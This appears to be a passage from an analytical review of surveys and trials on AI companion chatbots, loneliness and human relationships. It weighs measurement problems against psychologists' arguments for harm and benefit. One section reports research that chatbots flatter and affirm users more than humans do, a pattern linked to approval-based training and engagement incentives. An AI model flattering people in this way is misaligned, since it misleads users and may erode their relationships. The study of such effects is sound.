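Among chatbot users, 13 percent said chatbots help their "relationships with other people", 15 percent said they hurt them and 72 percent said neither. The gap between 13 and 15 is too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size. Axios' *Match Group says singles want AI help* reported the same answers as 6 and 7 percent of all adults, which is correct but makes both effects look rarer because half of adults don't use chatbots. Most of the users surveyed use chatbots for searches and work, so there is little reason to expect an effect on their friendships. Only about 200 of the 2,605 users would have been people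 who turn to chatbots for companionship, and their answers could differ greatly from the average.

### Teenagers

For *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), Pew surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, each with a parent, between 25 September and 9 October 2025. Sixty-four percent of the teenagers said they had used chatbots. Sixteen percent had used them for casual conversation and 12 percent for emotional support or advice. The list of uses did not include companionship, so there is no teenage equivalent of the 4 percent for adults.

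Twenty-one percent of Black teenagers had sought emotional support from a chatbot, compared with 13 percent of Hispanic and 8 percent of White teenagers. The survey doesn't explain the difference. ConnectSafely's *AI Chatbots & Teen Social Emotional Skills*, which draws on an earlier Pew report, says that 14 percent of teenagers from lower- and middle-income homes used Character.AI, a higher share than among those from richer homes. The 14 percent figure is twice Pew's figure for adults under 30, which is another reason to worry about how well Sensor Tower's panel covers minors.

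In Pew's survey, only 51 percent of parents said their teenager uses chatbots, and 28 percent weren't sure. Fifty-eight percent said they would not be OK with their child getting emotional support from one. Pew reached the teenagers through their parents, so some teenagers may not have reported uses their parents dislike.

### How wording changes the numbers

The Imagining the Digital Future Center classed 27 percent of online adults as AI companion users, nearly seven times Pew's 4 percent, yet the two surveys largely agree. The polling firm YouGov conducted the centre's survey from 18 to 22 May 2026, screening 4,031 adults and questioning 1,000 who qualified. To qualify, people had to use AI at least a few times a year and for at least one of seven purposes, the first of which was "to amuse or entertain themselves".

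The 1,000 companion users also said which of these things they had done in the past six months. Multiplying each share by 0.27 gives a rough figure for all online adults.

| Purpose | Share of "companion users" | Approximate share of online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 66% | 18% |
| Personal advice | 38% | 10% |
| Discussing feelings | 32% | 9% |
| Sharing thoughts and experiences | 29% | 8% |
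| Loneliness | 20% | 5% |
| Role-play scenarios | 17% | 5% |
| Romantic chat | 9% | 2% |

The 10 percent for personal advice matches Pew's figure for emotional support or advice, and the 5 percent for loneliness is close to Pew's 4 percent for companionship. The agreement is partly luck, since the wording differs, but it shows that the 27 percent comes mostly from a wide definition. Even role-play is ambiguous, because the centre describes it in its list as acting out scenarios people "might face", which would include rehearsing a job interview.

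Few of these people rely on companion apps. Eight percent had used Character.AI in the past six months, and 1 percent used it more than any other chatbot. ChatGPT was the main chatbot for 54 percent and Gemini for 27 percent, so most AI companionship in this broad sense happens in apps that Sensor Tower counts as assistants.

In its August summary, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) reported that 31 percent of companion users consider their chatbot a friend and 36 percent feel emotionally connected to at least one chatbot. But 59 percent would rather talk with friends or family than with AI, and only 11 percent (about 3 percent of online adults) would rather talk with AI.

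YouGov's own poll, *AI Usage* (2026), is harder to reconcile with Pew's. It surveyed 1,082 adult citizens between 1 and 5 April, and 14 percent of those asked said they had used AI to "engage in conversation for companionship". One likely reason for the difference is that YouGov asked whether people had *ever used* AI this way, so a single experiment counts, while Pew asked whether they *ever use* it, which sounds more like a habit. YouGov also draws on an opt-in panel of online survey volunteers, who may be keener to try new technology. Sixty percent of them had looked up an answer with AI, compared with the 42 percent of Pew's sample who use chatbots to search. However, a keener sample can't explain the whole difference, because YouGov's figure is less than one and a half times Pew's for searching but three and a half times Pew's for companionship.

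The highest figure comes from the marketing agency VML, whose *The Future 100* (2026) reports that 49 percent of Gen Z have "already formed a meaningful relationship with AI". VML's *Synthetic humans* (2026) reports that 37 percent can see themselves falling in love with an AI companion. The agency surveyed 15,639 adults in 16 countries, including China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, between 24 September and 3 November 2025. Only about 1,000 of them lived in the United States. Another Axios report set the 49 percent beside Pew's 4 percent without mentioning this, as though both described Americans.

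The phrase "meaningful relationship" is also open to interpretation. A student who revises with ChatGPT every evening could reasonably say yes without ever using it for company. The result is well above the 36 percent of online Americans under 30 who meet the Elon definition, which is itself loose because it includes people who use AI for fun. Either many respondents had something other than companionship in mind, or young people elsewhere are much more attached to AI than young Americans are. VML also has some commercial reason to prefer the striking number, because it sells marketing to brands and the report is a trend forecast for them.

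### Romantic relationships

In YouGov's poll, 1 percent of respondents said they already had a romantic relationship with a chatbot companion, and 1 percent said they had formed a deep emotional bond with one. Seventy-eight percent said they could definitely never have a romance with one. The margin of error for the poll as a whole was nearly four points, so the 1 percent figure suggests that romantic relationships with chatbots are rare but is too imprecise to show how rare.

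Broader wording again produces higher figures. When the polling company Verasight surveyed 1,000 adults in November 2025, 6 percent said they had ever felt "an emotional or romantic connection" with a chatbot (*Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot*, 2025). That figure includes people whose connection was not romantic and people who no longer feel it. In May 2026, Verasight asked a hypothetical question, and 8 percent said they were at least somewhat likely to consider AI as a romantic partner, while 88 percent said "not likely at all" (*Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner*, 2026).

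Surveys of young adults find much higher rates. A Gallup survey for the Walton Family Foundation and Harvard Business Review found that 10 percent of people aged 18 to 28 interact with an AI girlfriend or boyfriend at least once a month. This can be consistent with YouGov's result because people of that age make up less than a fifth of American adults. Ten percent of them is just under 2 percent of all adults, in line with the Elon figure for romantic chat.

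*Secret Soulmates*, from the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University, reports an even higher share. Among adults aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married, 15 percent said they regularly interact with chatbots that simulate a romantic partner. The survey had 2,431 respondents, and a further 20 to 30 percent had at least experimented, according to Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates*. These figures are hard to reconcile with Pew's finding that 7 percent of adults under 30 use chatbots for companionship of any kind. Some people may flirt with a simulated partner for amusement and not consider it companionship, but that would have to be true of a great many of them to explain the gap. If the institute is even roughly right, though, much romantic use comes from people who already have a partner, which doesn't fit the idea that users have given up on human relationships.

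The highest figure is almost certainly wrong. The Independent's *Nearly a third of Americans have had a 'romantic relationship'* describes a survey by Vantage Point Counseling Services in which 28 percent reported an "intimate or romantic" relationship with an AI and 54 percent reported a relationship of some kind. Pew found that only 49 percent of adults use chatbots. If both surveys were right, more than half of chatbot users would have had an intimate or romantic relationship with one. Respondents evidently understood "relationship" very loosely. The 54 percent includes people who regard AI as a work colleague, and Geo News' *Nearly 28% Americans admit to having 'intimate or romantic' relation with AI* notes that Siri, the voice assistant on iPhones, was among the five systems people named most. Tom's Guide's *Study* (2026) repeats the 28 percent figure but attributes it to the Institute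 for Family Studies, a different organisation.

Tom's Guide also cites an October 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, in which one in five students said they had had a romantic relationship with an AI or knew someone who had. Asking about acquaintances makes a rare behaviour look more common, because everyone who has heard about the same classmate can answer yes. YouGov asked the two questions separately and found that about 6 percent knew someone who had had such a relationship, while 1 percent had had one themselves.

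### Why people try companion apps

Most of these polls are about AI in general. Match Group asked specifically about companion apps when it surveyed about 1,000 US singles aged 18 to 39 between 13 April and 8 May 2026. Match Group's *AI Is Everywhere. Romance is Still Off-Limits* (2026) reports that 12 percent of the singles aged 18 to 24 had tried a companion app in the past three months. This figure describes young single people rather than the general public, and some coverage of the June report wrongly credited it to Sensor Tower.

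Respondents could give several reasons. The most common was boredom and entertainment, at 45 percent, followed by role-play and simulation at 43 percent, building genuine connection at 38 percent and processing emotions at 26 percent. Match Group concluded that for those who experiment with companion apps "the motivation is rarely connection", but 38 percent is too large a share to call rare.

The ranking is fragile. If the respondents' ages were evenly spread, about 320 of them were between 18 and 24, and 12 percent of 320 is fewer than 40 people. The gap between boredom and connection would then be about three people. The question also covers anyone who tried an app, including those who deleted it the same day. People who use an app for months account for more of the hours and may have different reasons.

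Match Group has an interest in showing that singles still want human partners, and the same release promotes AI for writing profiles and starting conversations, which are features that dating apps can sell. This is a reason to trust the survey's figures more than the company's interpretation of them, though it doesn't make the survey false.

Two in five singles said they would refuse to date someone who uses a companion app, as did 51 percent of single women aged 18 to 24. People don't always follow such rules once they meet someone they like. But disapproval this widespread could still lead users to hide their use, even in an anonymous survey, which would make the low estimates somewhat too low.

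### How few users could produce so many hours

Four percent of adults could plausibly account for Sensor Tower's 705 million hours a quarter, which is about 470 million minutes a day. Four percent of 270 million adults is 10.8 million people, so each would have to spend about 44 minutes a day with a companion. That is a lot, but many people spend at least as long on a television series.

The table repeats the sum for other survey answers.

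| Group assumed to account for all the hours | People | Minutes a day each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% who have a romantic relationship with a chatbot (YouGov) | 2.7 million | 174 |
| 3% who use Character.AI (Gottfried and colleagues) | 8.1 million | 58 |
| 4% who use chatbots for companionship (Gottfried and colleagues) | 10.8 million | 44 |
| 14% who have ever used AI for companionship (YouGov) | 37.8 million | 12 |

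It is implausible that everyone in the first row spends nearly three hours a day using chatbots, so people in romantic relationships with chatbots probably don't account for most of the time. The figures in the other rows are all believable, so the surveys are consistent with the reported hours.

None of the rows is an estimate of real use, because the surveys cover a different group of people from the one whose hours Sensor Tower counted. Pew's 4 percent includes people who confide only in ChatGPT and add nothing to the companion total. If they were half of the group, the other half would have to average 87 minutes a day to account for the total. But the 4 percent leaves out teenagers, as well as adults who play fantasy adventures on Character.AI and don't consider it companionship. Including them would lower the average.

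An average also doesn't show how unevenly people use an app. Suppose, again with invented proportions, that a tenth of the 10.8 million accounted for half of the hours. They would average over three and a half hours a day with a companion, and the rest would average about 24 minutes. No survey of the general public includes enough of these heavy users to study.

### What the public believes

Between 22 and 28 June 2026, in the days after Sensor Tower's release, Pew asked 3,488 US adults whether chatbots help or hurt people who use them for support with loneliness. In Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026), 39 percent said chatbots do more to hurt, 19 percent said they do more to help, 14 percent said neither and 27 percent weren't sure. Answers were similar for depression, with 36 percent saying hurt and 17 percent help, but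 closer for stress, with 29 percent saying hurt and 22 percent help.

Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic about chatbots' effect on lonely people, with 49 percent saying they do more to hurt than help, although this is the age group most likely to use them for emotional support. Among people aged 65 and over, 40 percent weren't sure. Asian adults, whom Pew interviewed only in English, were the only racial or ethnic group more likely to say chatbots help lonely people (37 percent) than hurt them (25 percent).

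These answers measure people's beliefs about the effects of chatbots rather than the effects themselves. Only 4 percent of adults use chatbots for companionship, so nearly everyone was judging an experience they haven't had, perhaps based on news stories about lawsuits and suicides. Young people may know more users personally, but they can't know how a lonely friend would have fared without the chatbot. People were also much more pessimistic about lonely strangers than chatbot users were about themselves in February, when 15 percent said chatbots hurt their own relationships. The two questions differ too much for a strict comparison, and users may not notice harm that builds up slowly.

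## Why psychologists expect harm, and why some expect benefit

Psychologists who share the public's pessimism about chatbots and loneliness explain how chatbots would cause harm, while more hopeful researchers explain how they would help. A systematic review by the psychologist Andree Hartanto and colleagues, summarised in Singapore Management University's *Romancing AI love machine*, lists benefits including emotional support, enjoyment and personal development, and risks including emotional dependence, compulsive use and the loss of human relationships. The arguments for harm and benefit imply different results, so studies can in principle distinguish between them.

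### How a companion could do harm

In the La Nación article that Grupo de Diarios América republished, the psychiatrist Marian Rojas Estapé says an AI is comfortable company because it rarely contradicts people, doesn't tire, has no wounds of its own and needs nothing back. She worries that people who get used to this may become less tolerant of disagreement, waiting and discomfort, and of the effort of explaining, listening and making up after a quarrel. In her view, human relationships change people by confronting them with someone different from themselves, and a person who always retreats to an AI that validates them could lose some of their capacity to love.

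Companion apps could harm people's relationships in two ways. After an evening with a companion that replies at once, a boyfriend who takes three hours to answer a text may seem worse by comparison. People may also lose practice, and someone who hasn't had to settle an argument for a year may get worse at it. If comparison is the cause, the effect should appear quickly and fade once the person stops using the app, whereas a loss of skill should develop slowly and last longer.

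*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) leans towards comparison, arguing that chatbots change what people expect from conversation. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults' relationships with AI companions, offers some support. Some participants described a largely one-sided relationship that felt easy and let them focus almost entirely on their own needs. The researchers infer from these accounts that human relationships may come to feel burdensome as a result.

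Bárbara Ayub, a psychologist, says AI tends to tell people what they want to hear and always has an answer, at any hour. She says this lowers their tolerance of frustration and makes it harder for them to face uncertainty. She contrasts this with conventional therapy, which has set times, stages and pauses, so her argument best fits people who use a chatbot as a therapist. It also applies to people who want a chatbot to tell them they were right in a family argument.

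There are good reasons to expect chatbots to flatter their users. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out that developers typically train AI models to win approval in short, separate exchanges, although people then use them for months. Companies also have a commercial incentive to maximise time spent and return visits. According to betterhalfai's *When AI doesn't just erode skills*, a *Science* paper found that chatbots affirmed users 49 percent more often than humans did in the same situations.

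Ayub's argument implies that a less flattering companion would do less harm. *Effects of AI Companions’ Sycophancy and Emotional Mimicry on Consumers’ Continuance Intention* found in an experiment that less sycophantic companions gave better social support. Rojas Estapé's concern would still apply, because even a blunt chatbot never needs the user's help.

Carolina Sánchez Agostini, who teaches the psychology of relationships at Universidad Austral in Argentina, notes that AI can supply bodies, ages and scenarios on demand. She asks, without answering, what happens when people get used to desire without limits or consequences, and how far this could distance them from real partners. If her concern is right, people who use companions for sex or romance would become less satisfied with human partners, while people who use them for fantasy adventures would not. One woman in *The Arc of Artificial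 Romance* said that talking to her AI companion had made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. That fits the prediction, but she might already have been losing interest in him.

The simplest argument for harm is displacement: time with an AI companion may replace time with friends. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious version, in which the AI changes whom people turn to. Someone asks ChatGPT to help with a tense email, mentions how angry they are with a colleague and gets a kind reply. The next time they are upset, they are more likely to go to the chatbot first, and each good experience makes a friend seem less reliable by comparison.

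The friends of people who use AI companions can lose support too. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) notes that human relationships are reciprocal, so a shift towards AI companions could weaken the wider networks through which people support one another. Surveys that measure only how users feel would miss this loss.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) adds that relationships with AI companions have no natural endpoint. Sensor Tower cited almost the same feature to explain why people spend so long on the apps. The paper describes the causal links it proposes as speculative, but the overlap shows that what makes a companion app commercially successful could also make it hard to leave.

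The last argument for harm is that people may confide in an AI companion without getting the closeness they would get from a friend. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) explains that people grow closer when one reveals something risky and the other confides something in return. An AI has nothing of its own to confide, and although a companion app can generate a secret for its character, the character risks nothing by telling it. The argument fails if closeness requires only an attentive reply. A Stanford study found lower wellbeing among users who disclosed more to their companions, but that link doesn't show whether closeness requires both sides to take a risk.

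### How a companion could help

The main argument for benefit is that people feel less lonely when they feel heard. Shi and colleagues observe that people hold back from confiding in friends because they fear embarrassment, judgment or being a burden. A chatbot removes much of that fear. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) write in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* that people apply to technology the expectations they have of other people, so a system that acknowledges a worry and invites them to say more can give them a sense of attention, even if it doesn't understand or care.

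If the argument is right, users should feel relief quickly, especially when the replies fit what they have said. The argument doesn't cover how long the relief lasts. In a two-week trial described in SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026), new students who chatted with an AI companion ended up no less lonely than those who kept a one-sentence diary.

Another possible benefit is practice. Maia Szalavitz, quoted in The Week's *Are AI lovers replacing humans?*, sees "real promise" for AI in psychotherapy and in teaching social skills. A shy person could rehearse asking a colleague to dinner and make mistakes without consequences. In interviews with 18 users, *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026) found that companions allowed this kind of social rehearsal but also carried risks of over-reliance and withdrawal.

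But rehearsal is useful only if it resembles the real conversation, in which the other person may say no. Users learn little about how a colleague will respond from a companion that welcomes every clumsy opening, so Ayub's objection to flattery also weakens the case for this benefit. Szalavitz is also wary of the companies, and compares companions to drugs that save lives in treatment but become dangerous when companies market them without restraint.

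Kate Devlin, who studies AI and society at King's College London, told Katie Couric Media for *The Real Problem With AI Companions* that some companions had helped users seek deeper connections with people, and that deeper isolation had not meaningfully shown up in her research. Marita Skjuve of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, who has interviewed users repeatedly over time, considers the risk of serious harm relatively low for most healthy adults. The article adds that this assessment does not apply to children or vulnerable adults, whom the warnings are mostly about. Interviews may also give too favourable a picture, because people who were harmed or lost interest may be less willing to keep taking part.

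Sometimes no one else is available, because friends and therapists are asleep at two in the morning or because someone has quarrelled with the person they would normally talk to. *Digital Companionship* (2025) interviewed a 40-year-old woman whose chronic disability makes it hard for her to leave home. She said Replika gave her stability and reassurance that she struggles to find with people. Fourteen of the 15 Replika users in the study described similar gaps in the support they had from others, and the paper concluded that users were adding to their human relationships rather than replacing them. For such people, a fair test would compare an evening with the app to an evening alone rather than to an evening with a friend.

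The philosopher Neil McArthur makes a broader case for acceptance in Coast Reporter's *More people are considering AI lovers, and we shouldn't judge*. He argues that most people have several relationships that meet different needs, so a person can get affirmation from an AI and still be challenged by other people. He adds that human relationships also carry risks, since relationship distress is strongly linked to mental illness. He cites a preliminary study in which an interest in romantic fantasy, rather than loneliness, predicted who wanted a relationship with an AI. He believes others should respect people's intimate choices when they harm no one else.

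That principle is a reason not to shame users, but it doesn't show that the relationships are good for them, because people can freely choose things that make them lonelier. McArthur acknowledges several risks, including poor privacy, chatbots that encourage destructive behaviour, and companies that close or change apps that users have become attached to. He wants regulation and education to address them. He also concedes that neither side has much long-term data.

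McArthur and Rojas Estapé disagree mainly about whether habits carry over from one relationship to another. She expects someone who gets used to an AI's compliance to want the same from a husband, while he expects people to keep the two apart. Managers who give orders all day can avoid giving them to their families, but not all of them do, and neither Rojas Estapé nor McArthur offers evidence about how often companion users keep the two relationships apart.

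### Why effects may depend on the user

*How AI companions could deepen social inequality* (Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, *Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026) argues that both sides may be right about different people. The paper is a framework built on existing research, not a new experiment (SmarterArticles, *The Loneliness Divide*, 2026). People with strong family ties and friendships tend to use a companion as a supplement. They might rehearse a difficult conversation, or manage stress until a friend is free. People who are isolated, or who can't easily get mental health care, are more likely to use it as a substitute. They then get less practice with people and lose social skills, which makes human company harder to find and the companion more attractive.

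The paper calls this a "rich-get-richer" pattern. It predicts that the same use improves life for connected people and worsens it for isolated people, widening the gap between them. Heavy use by lonely people isn't enough to show this pattern, because they might use companions heavily even if the apps helped them. An average across all users could be near zero and hide both effects.

By contrast, if companions help people who have no one else, isolated people should benefit most. Chen and colleagues' results fit this prediction better. They surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in the Chinese city of Guangzhou, 168 of whom used AI for companionship. Among people with relatively weak social networks, users scored 1.6 points lower on a loneliness scale than non-users. Among people with relatively strong networks, the difference was only 0.7 points, which may be partly because they had less loneliness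 to relieve.

The survey does not refute the inequality argument. It measured respondents only once, so it can't show whether the isolated users were becoming more or less lonely, and people who were already less lonely may have been more inclined to try the technology. The respondents also weren't a random sample, and older people in Guangzhou may use AI differently from young Americans. Users who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier, which is compatible with either argument.

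The inequality argument also has a gap, because an AI companion can't replace friends someone doesn't have. For a very isolated person, the harm would have to come from making less effort to find new friends, which is harder to observe than spending fewer evenings with old ones. How long the isolation would otherwise have lasted also matters. A student in her first month in a new city may need company only until she makes friends, but a widower who can't leave his apartment may have no prospect of making any.

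### Where the arguments are weakest

Loss of tolerance is central to the specialists' warnings, but researchers have measured it only indirectly. In the closest study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found that three weeks with a sycophantic AI lowered people's satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. But a person can be dissatisfied with a friend and still be patient with them. To measure tolerance itself, researchers would have to observe behaviour, such as how long two friends keep working at a real disagreement before one gives up.

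The evidence for displacement is stronger. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT users randomly assigned to two weeks without AI assistants had more in-person contact with people. But most of them used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so the result may not apply to companion apps. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a research review, reports evidence of displacement and dependency in some users but says stronger long-term evidence about cause is still needed.

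Similar fears about the early internet only partly held up. In 1998, a team led by Robert Kraut at Carnegie Mellon University reported small rises in loneliness and depression among new internet users, according to SmarterArticles. When the team followed up with the same households, most of the harm had faded. But in a second, larger sample, internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less support. This is the pattern that the 2026 inequality paper describes.

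The precedent is only moderately reassuring, because the internet connected people to one another. *Can’t help falling in love… with a bot?* cites research in which online platforms eased loneliness when people used them to form new relationships, but could deepen withdrawal when they replaced meeting in person. As more people went online in the 1990s, a lonely user had more people to write to, whereas a Replika user gains no one to talk to when others install the app. Still, Kraut's first result would have misled anyone who treated it as final, and most experiments on AI companionship are far shorter than his follow-up.

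A companion app can also relieve loneliness tonight and still do harm over months. Loneliness is unpleasant, which pushes people to seek company. A man who phones a friend on two lonely evenings a week might install a companion app, feel better on both evenings and then phone only once a week. He may rate every conversation with the app as helpful, yet after six months he has had 26 fewer conversations with friends. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a similar pattern over two years, but its evidence comes from Reddit posts and interviews, which can't establish that the companions caused it.

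The relief could also lead people to seek more company. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that loneliness makes people more alert to rejection and leads them to expect social encounters to go badly. If a companion eases that fear, the man might phone his friend more often. The long-term effect depends partly on whether loneliness was driving him towards people or keeping him away from them, which may vary from person to person. Researchers can't determine that effect by asking people how they feel after a single chat.

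| Mechanism | Prediction | Study that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| An undemanding partner lowers tolerance | Users give up sooner in disagreements with people | Experiment over several months that observes friends or couples discussing a real dispute |
| Flattery weakens tolerance of frustration | A flattering companion does more harm than a frank one | Randomised comparison of two versions of the same companion |
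| Desire gets used to having no limits | Romantic and sexual users become less satisfied with human partners | Longitudinal study of couples, starting before either partner uses a companion |
| Time with AI displaces people | Users see people more when they stop using the app | Experiment in which a random half of users stop, with records of social contact |
| Confiding in an AI builds no closeness | Confiding in a person reduces loneliness more | Random assignment to confide in a person, an AI or a diary |
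| Feeling heard relieves loneliness | Loneliness falls soon after a chat, and more when replies are attentive | Short experiment that varies the replies |
| Practice builds confidence | Users start more conversations with people | Randomised trial that tracks later conversations |
| A companion helps when no one else is available | Isolated people benefit most | Randomised trial among isolated people, compared with no companion |
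| Connected people supplement and isolated people substitute | The gap in loneliness between them widens | Longitudinal study that measures social ties before use begins |

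## Controlled experiments

Experiments can test several of these predictions. Researchers randomly assign some people to talk to a chatbot, so the groups should be about equally lonely at the start, and a difference at the end is probably due to the chatbot. Most experiments so far have paid volunteers to spend 5 to 15 minutes a day with a chatbot that the researchers built or chose. People usually feel better right after a chat, but most trials that ran for weeks found no lasting gain.

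### Relief within fifteen minutes

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) ran four experiments for *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, which later appeared in the Journal of Consumer Research. In the first, people recruited online spent 15 minutes on one activity and rated their loneliness from 0 to 100 before and after.

| Activity | People analysed | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
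| Chatting with an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatting with a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Chatting with an AI they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The AI and the human partner brought almost the same relief, but the groups were too small to establish the claim, based on this result, that a companion works as well as a person. Calculated from the published test statistics, the true difference could be anywhere from about 6 points in the AI's favour to about 7 in the person's, which is as large as the relief itself. The human partner was also a stranger doing the same paid task, so the result doesn't show how a companion compares with a friend.

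The researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for failing one confusingly worded question, though the results held when they included those people. Assignment to groups was also not fully random. Anyone who waited more than a minute for a human partner was moved to the group that talked to a chatbot disguised as a human, and the analysis kept only the 37 percent of that group who believed the disguise.

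A later experiment with 1,381 people is a stronger test of the "feeling heard" argument because it varied the replies. Everyone talked to GPT-4 for 15 minutes, but the model's instructions differed. One version was a caring companion called Jessie. Another was a formal assistant that helped with any topic but showed no emotion, and a third could only do arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and hardly changed with the third version.

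People who talked to the companion rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100, compared with 25 for the assistant and 12 for the limited chatbot. In a statistical analysis of the difference in relief, feeling heard mattered more than twice as much as how competent the chatbot seemed. This finding is weaker than the rest because the experiment randomized which chatbot people got, but not how heard they felt, and people rated both feelings in the same sitting. Someone in a good mood afterward may have given the chatbot high marks for everything.

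Asking people about loneliness before a chat might also prompt them to report an improvement afterwards, so De Freitas and colleagues ran a last experiment with 713 people and asked only at the end. The average loneliness score was 25.6 for those who had talked to the companion and 36.9 for those who had talked to the limited chatbot. Asking twice therefore does not fully explain the relief, although participants could still have guessed that a friendly chatbot was supposed to make them feel less lonely.

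*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a research review, notes that earlier meta-analyses found no conclusive evidence that other technologies reliably reduce loneliness. A drop of this size after 15 minutes is therefore notable, even if it doesn't last.

### Whether the relief adds up

The week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues gives some idea of how long the effect lasts. One group talked for 15 minutes a day to a version of Jessie that remembered details from earlier conversations, and rated their loneliness before and after each chat. A control group only answered the loneliness questions, once a day. The analysis covered the 314 people in the chat group and the 362 controls who completed all seven days.

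Average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a chat to 30.7 after it, and it fell on every day of the week. After their chats, people were about 5 points less lonely than the controls, though the difference was statistically significant on only four of the seven days.

But the daily drops of 6 points did not add up over the week. From one day to the next, loneliness fell by only about a point, and it fell at least as fast among the controls, who had no chatbot. The researchers suggest that the daily check-in itself may have felt caring. The experiment therefore shows that a companion can bring relief each day for seven days, but not that a week with one reduces loneliness.

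The two-week trial of new university students mentioned earlier, in which a chatbot did no better than a diary, tested the second claim more directly. Some of the 296 students instead texted another first-year student picked at random, and only they became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). In her thesis on the trial, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li describes it as preregistered, meaning that she set out the plan before collecting the data.

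This result seems to contradict the first De Freitas experiment, where a stranger and an AI did equally well. The most likely reason is that the experiments differed in length. A stranger was no better than a chatbot over 15 minutes, but after two weeks of messages the stranger may have become an acquaintance. The strangers in this experiment were also at the same university as the participants and just as new to it, so texting them may have helped more than texting someone on the other side of the country.

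### A trial of Replika

Nearly all of these experiments used purpose-built chatbots, but Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, used a real companion app, Replika. They asked 183 American adults to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing the New York Times word games. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof, and the 155 who finished did their task an average of 6.6 days a week.

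Replika made no significant difference to loneliness, to social health (a questionnaire on friendships, family and belonging) or to how people thought the activity had affected their relationships. This trial is the most relevant to the apps that Sensor Tower counted, and it doesn't support claims that they help or harm their users.

However, the trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, and a trial that small will usually miss any effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread, and on most questionnaires about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. Using Replika for ten minutes a day could easily have a smaller effect, so it could have helped or harmed people somewhat without the trial detecting it.

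The one difference was that the Replika users scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale of desire to connect after one week and again after two. The difference had gone by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret the higher scores as a wish to connect with other people, which would fit the hope that companions encourage users to seek company. But the scale measures whether people want or need someone to talk to, support, or company "right now", so a high score could equally mean that Replika had not met those needs.

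The people who saw Replika as more humanlike also thought it had helped their relationships more. But their scores on the social health questionnaire were no better, so they may just have liked Replika more. The 31 users with more signs of vulnerability, such as loneliness, low self-esteem or mental health conditions, did not report a larger effect on their social lives than the other 47.

Replika wasn't habit-forming for most of these people either. Four weeks after the trial, 22 percent of those who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using it, compared with 62 percent for the word games. This matches Sensor Tower's finding that companion apps lose many of their new users early. It also shows a weakness of every trial that gives a companion to people who didn't ask for one. Such trials include few people who would become attached, and those are the people the public worries about.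 In this trial, only 14 people kept using Replika.

### A contrary result

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a longer trial, did find a benefit. For six weeks, students at several institutions could use a wellbeing app called Flourish as often as they liked, but at least twice a week, while other students did not have the app. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, as it tends to when students make friends, but it fell faster in the group with the app. By the sixth week, that group also reported more positive feelings, by about a third of a standard deviation.

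Flourish is meant to improve wellbeing, whereas Replika is meant to be a friend or partner, so the result may be better evidence about chatbots designed to improve wellbeing than about companion apps. The other students were given no alternative activity, so the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of any regular activity that makes people feel looked after. In the Canadian trial, writing a one-sentence diary worked as well as using a chatbot.

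### Text, voice and time spent

The most publicized trial is a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more expressive one. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss anything they liked, a set personal topic such as what they were grateful for, or a set impersonal topic.

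The trial did not randomly assign how long people talked. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, ranging from 1 minute to almost 28. The table therefore separates the effects of what was randomly assigned from associations with time spent talking. The figures are regression coefficients, and a minus sign means a better outcome.

| Outcome | Neutral voice instead of text (assigned) | Expressive voice instead of text (assigned) | More time per day (chosen) |
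|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

At equal amounts of use, people who spoke to ChatGPT were slightly less lonely than those who typed. La Nación's article wrongly said that the research linked daily voice conversations to greater loneliness. The research linked greater loneliness to longer use, whether by voice or text. The mistake has some basis in the paper, because the advantage of voice shrank among heavy users, and those who spent a long time with the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text. But everyone in the trial used ChatGPT daily, so daily use can't explain why some were lonelier than others.

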